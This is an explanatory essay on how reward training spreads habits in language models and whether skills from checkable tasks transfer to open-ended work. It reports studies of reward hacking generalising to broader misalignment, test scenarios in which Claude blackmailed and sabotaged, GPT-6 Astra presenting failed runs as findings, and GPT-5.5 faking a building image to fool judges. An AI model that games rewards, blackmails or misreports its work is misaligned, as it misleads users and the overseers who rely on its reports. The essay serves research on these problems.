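One explanation for why habits spread widely is that a model's training text links behaviours to kinds of character. People who deliberately sabotage a client's software are usually malicious in other ways, so training a model to write insecure code may strengthen a malicious character in general. Training on the same code should have less effect if the code has an innocent explanation. Betley and colleagues tested this by training a model on requests for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, and the model supplied the code without becoming malicious elsewhere.

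MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same idea as a remedy, which they called inoculation prompting. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat affected its behaviour elsewhere much less. The replication with three tricks did not clearly confirm this. On two tests, its highest rates of misalignment came from models that had permission to cheat, but all the rates were low and the uncertainty was large.

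Researchers tested the reverse by telling Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS that cheating was evil and then rewarding them for it. They expected that repeatedly breaking such a rule would lead the models to behave badly in general, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the models never mentioned the rule in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it.

The table in *Teaching Claude Why* is better evidence. Two of its rows use training examples in which the AI behaves well in similar dilemmas. Misbehaviour fell to 15% in one row and to 3% in the other, where the examples gave fuller reasons. Reasons apply to more situations than a single action does, and they show more of the character who acts on them.

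The idea that a model has a single good or bad character is probably too simple. If it were right, models that did well on one test of good behaviour would usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. A single common factor explained only 28.2% of the variation, though this was more than the 15.3 to 20.8% expected by chance.

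According to Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes differently between habits that spread and habits that do not. On this view, reflexes such as a sensational writing style spread from graded tasks to ordinary use, while long plans to cheat do not, because they make sense only when there is something to gain from a grader. This view fits the behaviour of the Claude model trained on bad tasks, but Nostalgebraist based it on everyday use of other models, not a controlled experiment.

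### Variety and the associations left by pretraining

More varied training examples could increase or reduce spread. A model that can cheat in only three ways may memorise them, whereas one that needs a new trick each time might learn to look for weaknesses in general. But a model with many separate tricks may also have less reason to adopt a single identity as a cheat. The replication with the more varied environments found less misalignment, which favours the second possibility, but it also used different models and left out the invented documents, so it can't show that variety was the cause. A proper test would change only the number of tricks. EleutherAI, a research group, has built a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit that would suit this.

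Kutasov and colleagues directly varied the environments used to train good behaviour. They kept users' harmful requests the same but added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed. Claude then improved faster on the tests of blackmail and sabotage. The effect was small but significant, even though the added material contained no new lessons about how to behave.

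How far a habit spreads also depends on the starting model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen and GPT-OSS models received similar training on one set of exploits and then faced others. Qwen models exploited the new weaknesses more often only when asked to cheat, so the training had taught them a skill. GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked, which is closer to a habit.

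How far a habit spreads may depend on associations learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether reward had taught Claude to blackmail people, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar role the model relied on expectations about AI behaviour from pretraining, many of them probably drawn from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

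In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of a different model, Gemini. They attribute most of its safety-related behaviour to pretraining and imitation of example responses, and little to reward training. This surprised them, and they do not assume that it applies to other models.

Associations from pretraining could also explain why imitation spreads bad behaviour more readily than reward does. When a model is trained to imitate text it would rarely write, a change of character may be the easiest way to make that text likely. A model that already cheats sometimes and is rewarded for it may be able to cheat more often without changing anything else. Newer models' pretraining data also includes descriptions of coding assistants that cheat on tests but are otherwise helpful, which may weaken the link between cheating and malice.

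If so, changing the training text might limit how far a rewarded habit spreads. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reward training. But that training rewarded the model for avoiding harm, so it did not test whether the benefits would last under a reward that favours cheating.

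## Whether checkable tasks prepare models for open-ended work

Reward training works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Most paid work can't be checked this way. A manager who chooses which product to build may wait years to find out whether the choice was good, and can't try the alternative. How useful reward training is for such work depends on how far skills from checkable tasks carry over. Transfer between exam subjects is only part of that question, because open-ended work also takes longer and gives less feedback.

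### Tasks a model can repeat thousands of times

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a training task has to be repeatable in bulk as well as checkable. He calls this "grindability". To teach a model to add a feature to a program, a laboratory can make a thousand copies of the code and have a thousand agents work on them at once. GRPO needs this repetition because it scores each attempt against others that started from the same point.

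Patel used the idea to explain why models had been slow to learn computer use, meaning operating ordinary software through the screen. The results are easy to check, such as whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy. But a thousand agents can't practise buying the same thing on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Laboratories can build imitations of popular websites, though this takes a lot of labour. Patel accepted that there were other causes, including that base models learn from far less high-quality material that combines images with text, and that an hour of video takes up as much of a model's memory as about a million tokens of text.

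Patel expected computer use to improve once models could build the imitation websites themselves, and scores have risen since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 in Anthropic's own results, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The benchmark versions differ, so these scores don't form a single trend. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from practice on imitation websites.

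Other kinds of work are much harder to simulate. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and running an election campaign. Nobody can rerun Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate race eight times with different strategies and reward the ones that won. A model would have to learn the necessary skills from tasks it could repeat, or from very little experience of the work itself.

### How much one reward can teach

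Models need so much repetition partly because each rewarded attempt provides little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that when a model learns to predict text, each correct next token it is shown provides at most about 16 bits of information early in training, and about 3 bits once the model can guess most of the text. An attempt that is marked only as a success or failure provides at most one bit, however long it is.

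If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the result provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For the question about prime numbers, which the model answered correctly in three of eight attempts, this is about 0.95 bits. For a task with a 2% success rate it is only 0.14 bits, and for one with a 99% success rate it is 0.08. Using Ord's estimates of how long attempts are, we can compare the most that a model could learn from a million tokens:

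| Training | Tokens per result | Maximum information per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, late in training | 1 | 3,000,000 bits |
| Reward for a long mathematics solution | 10,000 | 100 bits |
| Reward for a software task that takes a person over an hour | 1,000,000 | 1 bit |

Ord suspects that this inefficiency narrows what models learn. Text prediction taught models about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other subjects that nobody had selected, so a better score on one benchmark usually came with improvements elsewhere. Reward training mostly improves performance on the tasks that a laboratory has selected. Ord therefore predicted that new models would have fewer abilities that surprised their developers.

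As Ord acknowledges, these figures are upper limits, and a reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. Some information is also more useful than the rest, and knowing whether a solution worked helps more than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on the internet. This matters because a model that already checks its work occasionally needs very little information to start doing so regularly. Zhu, Alur and Kang fit most of the benefit of reward training into a copy of a model with very few adjustable numbers. Ord's calculation is good evidence that reward is a slow way to teach facts, but a habit that takes few bits to strengthen could still be useful almost everywhere.

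One recent result counts against Ord's prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic found the model was substantially better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. It also beat most purpose-built systems on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. However, Anthropic may have changed the model's text training too, so reward training may not explain all of the improvement.

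Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued more broadly in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. We would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models were like the first. The comparison fits models that do well on benchmarks but disappoint in use, though it doesn't rule out that more varied practice would help.

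### Learning after training ends

In the June essay, Patel replies to complaints that training is inefficient. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so it may not matter that a model needs about a million times as much practice as a person. How quickly the finished model learns within a session matters more. AdA learned new tasks in minutes with fixed weights. If a language model could do the same at work, and could keep six months of experience in its context (the material it can consult while working), it might never need to change its weights.

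Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed reject a separate training phase. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton argued that all learning is continual. An agent is much simpler than the world it lives in, so its knowledge is always approximate and it has to keep learning as it acts. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". The best-known obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network has already learned. Sutton considers this problem entirely solvable. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

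GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games weaken the case that an agent must change its weights to learn something new. But those games are short enough for a model to keep everything relevant in its context. Patel points out that doing this for longer work takes a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. Its weights, by contrast, store about 0.075 bits per token of training text. Newer designs compress the context, but Patel thinks a model also has to turn experience into general lessons, as people do, instead of keeping a complete record.

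One way to do this is on-policy self-distillation. After a model has spent a week working for a company, a developer trains a copy without that week's context to match the predictions of the model that has it. The copy gets a training signal for every token and doesn't need a program to check the work. But it can learn only what the original model worked out during the week, so the method still depends on the original's ability to learn well in unfamiliar situations. Patel expects training on checkable tasks to give models at least enough of this ability to begin useful work.

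### From short tasks to long ones

Patel also doubted that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. His evidence was a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model may perform worse when it is deployed with a longer context than it had in training. Patel acknowledged that he might be reading too much into this. He probably was, because difficulty with inputs longer than any a model has processed before is a different problem from being unable to plan a long project.

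Small experiments provide more direct measurements. Yuan and colleagues tested models on string functions, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested them on word problems. Both found that rewarding models on shorter problems can improve their results on longer ones, though accuracy on the string functions fell with each function added to the chain. But these longer problems only need more of the same kind of step, whereas a month-long project involves changing plans and deciding what to do next.

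Tests of real models are harder to interpret. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and Ord cites its finding that the length of research engineering tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that progress was still rapid and getting harder to measure. This is strong evidence that models can do longer work than before, but it doesn't show that practice on short tasks was enough, because developers have been training models on longer tasks too.

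### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that skill on checkable tasks can extend far beyond the training problems. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, traces the progress from 2023, when models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a secondary school competition. By October 2026 OpenAI's AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

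The models could not have memorised these proofs, since nobody had found them before. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why language models knew so much about so many fields yet made no discoveries by connecting them. They now regularly make such discoveries in mathematics. A narrow set of tricks for competition problems would not be enough for this, so the models have become general in a strong sense, at least within mathematics.

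But mathematics is also about as well suited to repeated trial and error as a subject can be. A program can check any number of attempted proofs, and a failed attempt does no harm. Checking also makes long problems easier. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time almost never completes a forty-step problem. If a program catches each mistake and the model can try each step up to ten times, the model succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, after about 57 tries on average. Real proofs are harder than this, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. Still, someone building a business gets no such warning after a bad decision, and may not be able to reverse it.

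We also can't tell from these results how much reward training contributed. The systems combine a base model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, extensive reward training and a very large search. As the pass@k experiments showed, a base model with a reliable checker can also benefit from many attempts. A fair comparison would give the base model the same checker, software and computing budget as the trained model and count how many of the same theorems it could prove.

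### Choosing what to prove

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord argued that proving theorems is only one part of mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask, and the greatest of them have opened new fields, such as probability theory, that made new kinds of question possible. Ord saw very little evidence about whether AI systems could do either.

In May, AI disproved the accepted conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that went through them all, settling each in a microsecond, would not reach this one before the stars burned out. Ord also measures the value of a question in bits. A yes-or-no question contains everything in the final theorem except whether it is true, so if the theorem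 takes 200 bits to state, 199 of them are already in the question.

Developers have no good test of whether a question is worth asking, so they can't reliably reward models for asking good ones. The later proofs don't refute Ord's argument, because people posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 and the Navier–Stokes problem long before AI solved it. However, proving a hard theorem also involves asking good questions, because a mathematician usually has to find smaller statements that would help and choose them well. Rewarding finished proofs could therefore indirectly strengthen a model's ability to ask what would help prove a given theorem. Whether a statement helps with a proof is easier to judge than whether a whole new field would be interesting.

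Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord described, so their absence may matter less than it seems. That is a reasonable point about usefulness, but it leaves open whether training on proofs produces those abilities.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that by 2030 it would match the best experts in every field. He now thought that training on checkable tasks would produce AIs that excel at AI research, and that these would then solve the remaining problems. He had not concluded that such training produces general intelligence directly.

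This argument holds only if AI research is more like proving theorems than like running a business. Mathematicians want to understand ideas, so solving a long list of arbitrary problems has limited value to them. AI laboratories mainly want methods that work, and can test thousands of them. They also have convenient measures of success, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A method that does well on one measure is often useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it now generates images too.

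METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave Patel evidence that this had begun. After about eleven weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

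The estimate is weaker evidence about open-ended ability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index measures tasks that are easy to check and so could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, so people still supplied much of the judgement. Outsiders can't fully examine the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

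*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats many of the June doubts. Patel still describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything outside areas with many checkable measures. His forecast changed because he expects AI researchers to fix these weaknesses.

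Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. It is hard to turn a vague idea such as general intelligence into a number that a system can't raise by cheating. Patel suggested several measures, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar with small puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, yet Patel still considers the model narrow, which partly supports Wu's objection. A larger and more varied set of games might be a better measure, but researchers would have to keep replacing measures as models mastered them.

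People who build these systems are unsure how long such gaps will last. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a scenario in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but the gap between simulation and reality never closes. Millidge thought this unlikely because reward training already produces some generalisation in practice. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, thought weak judgement and poor self-checking might keep holding models back from one release to the next, but said it was hard to predict for how long.

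### Tests of real work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

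A high score may still be of little use. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who relied on the result would have had to notice the mistake and redo the experiment.

The next round had similar results for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach contractor level when analysing a data centre.

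GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models that do equally well on mostly checkable tests can therefore differ greatly in their ability to do real work. The lack of any passes is less informative than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It had dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that work.

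The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. Models are improving at work that no program can check, but Fable 5 still failed on most projects.

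Developers could try to train models for open-ended work by having another model judge it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the benchmark's researchers tried AI judges, the judges' automation rate for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software and inspect it, which is the kind of task current agents do worst.

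The AI judges ranked the models in the right order. GRPO also depends on comparisons, so a judge that scores every attempt too high could still provide a useful reward. But it would have to correctly rank attempts by the same model, including convincing fakes against honest attempts. If it scored a fake picture above an honest but plainer one, training would make faking more common.
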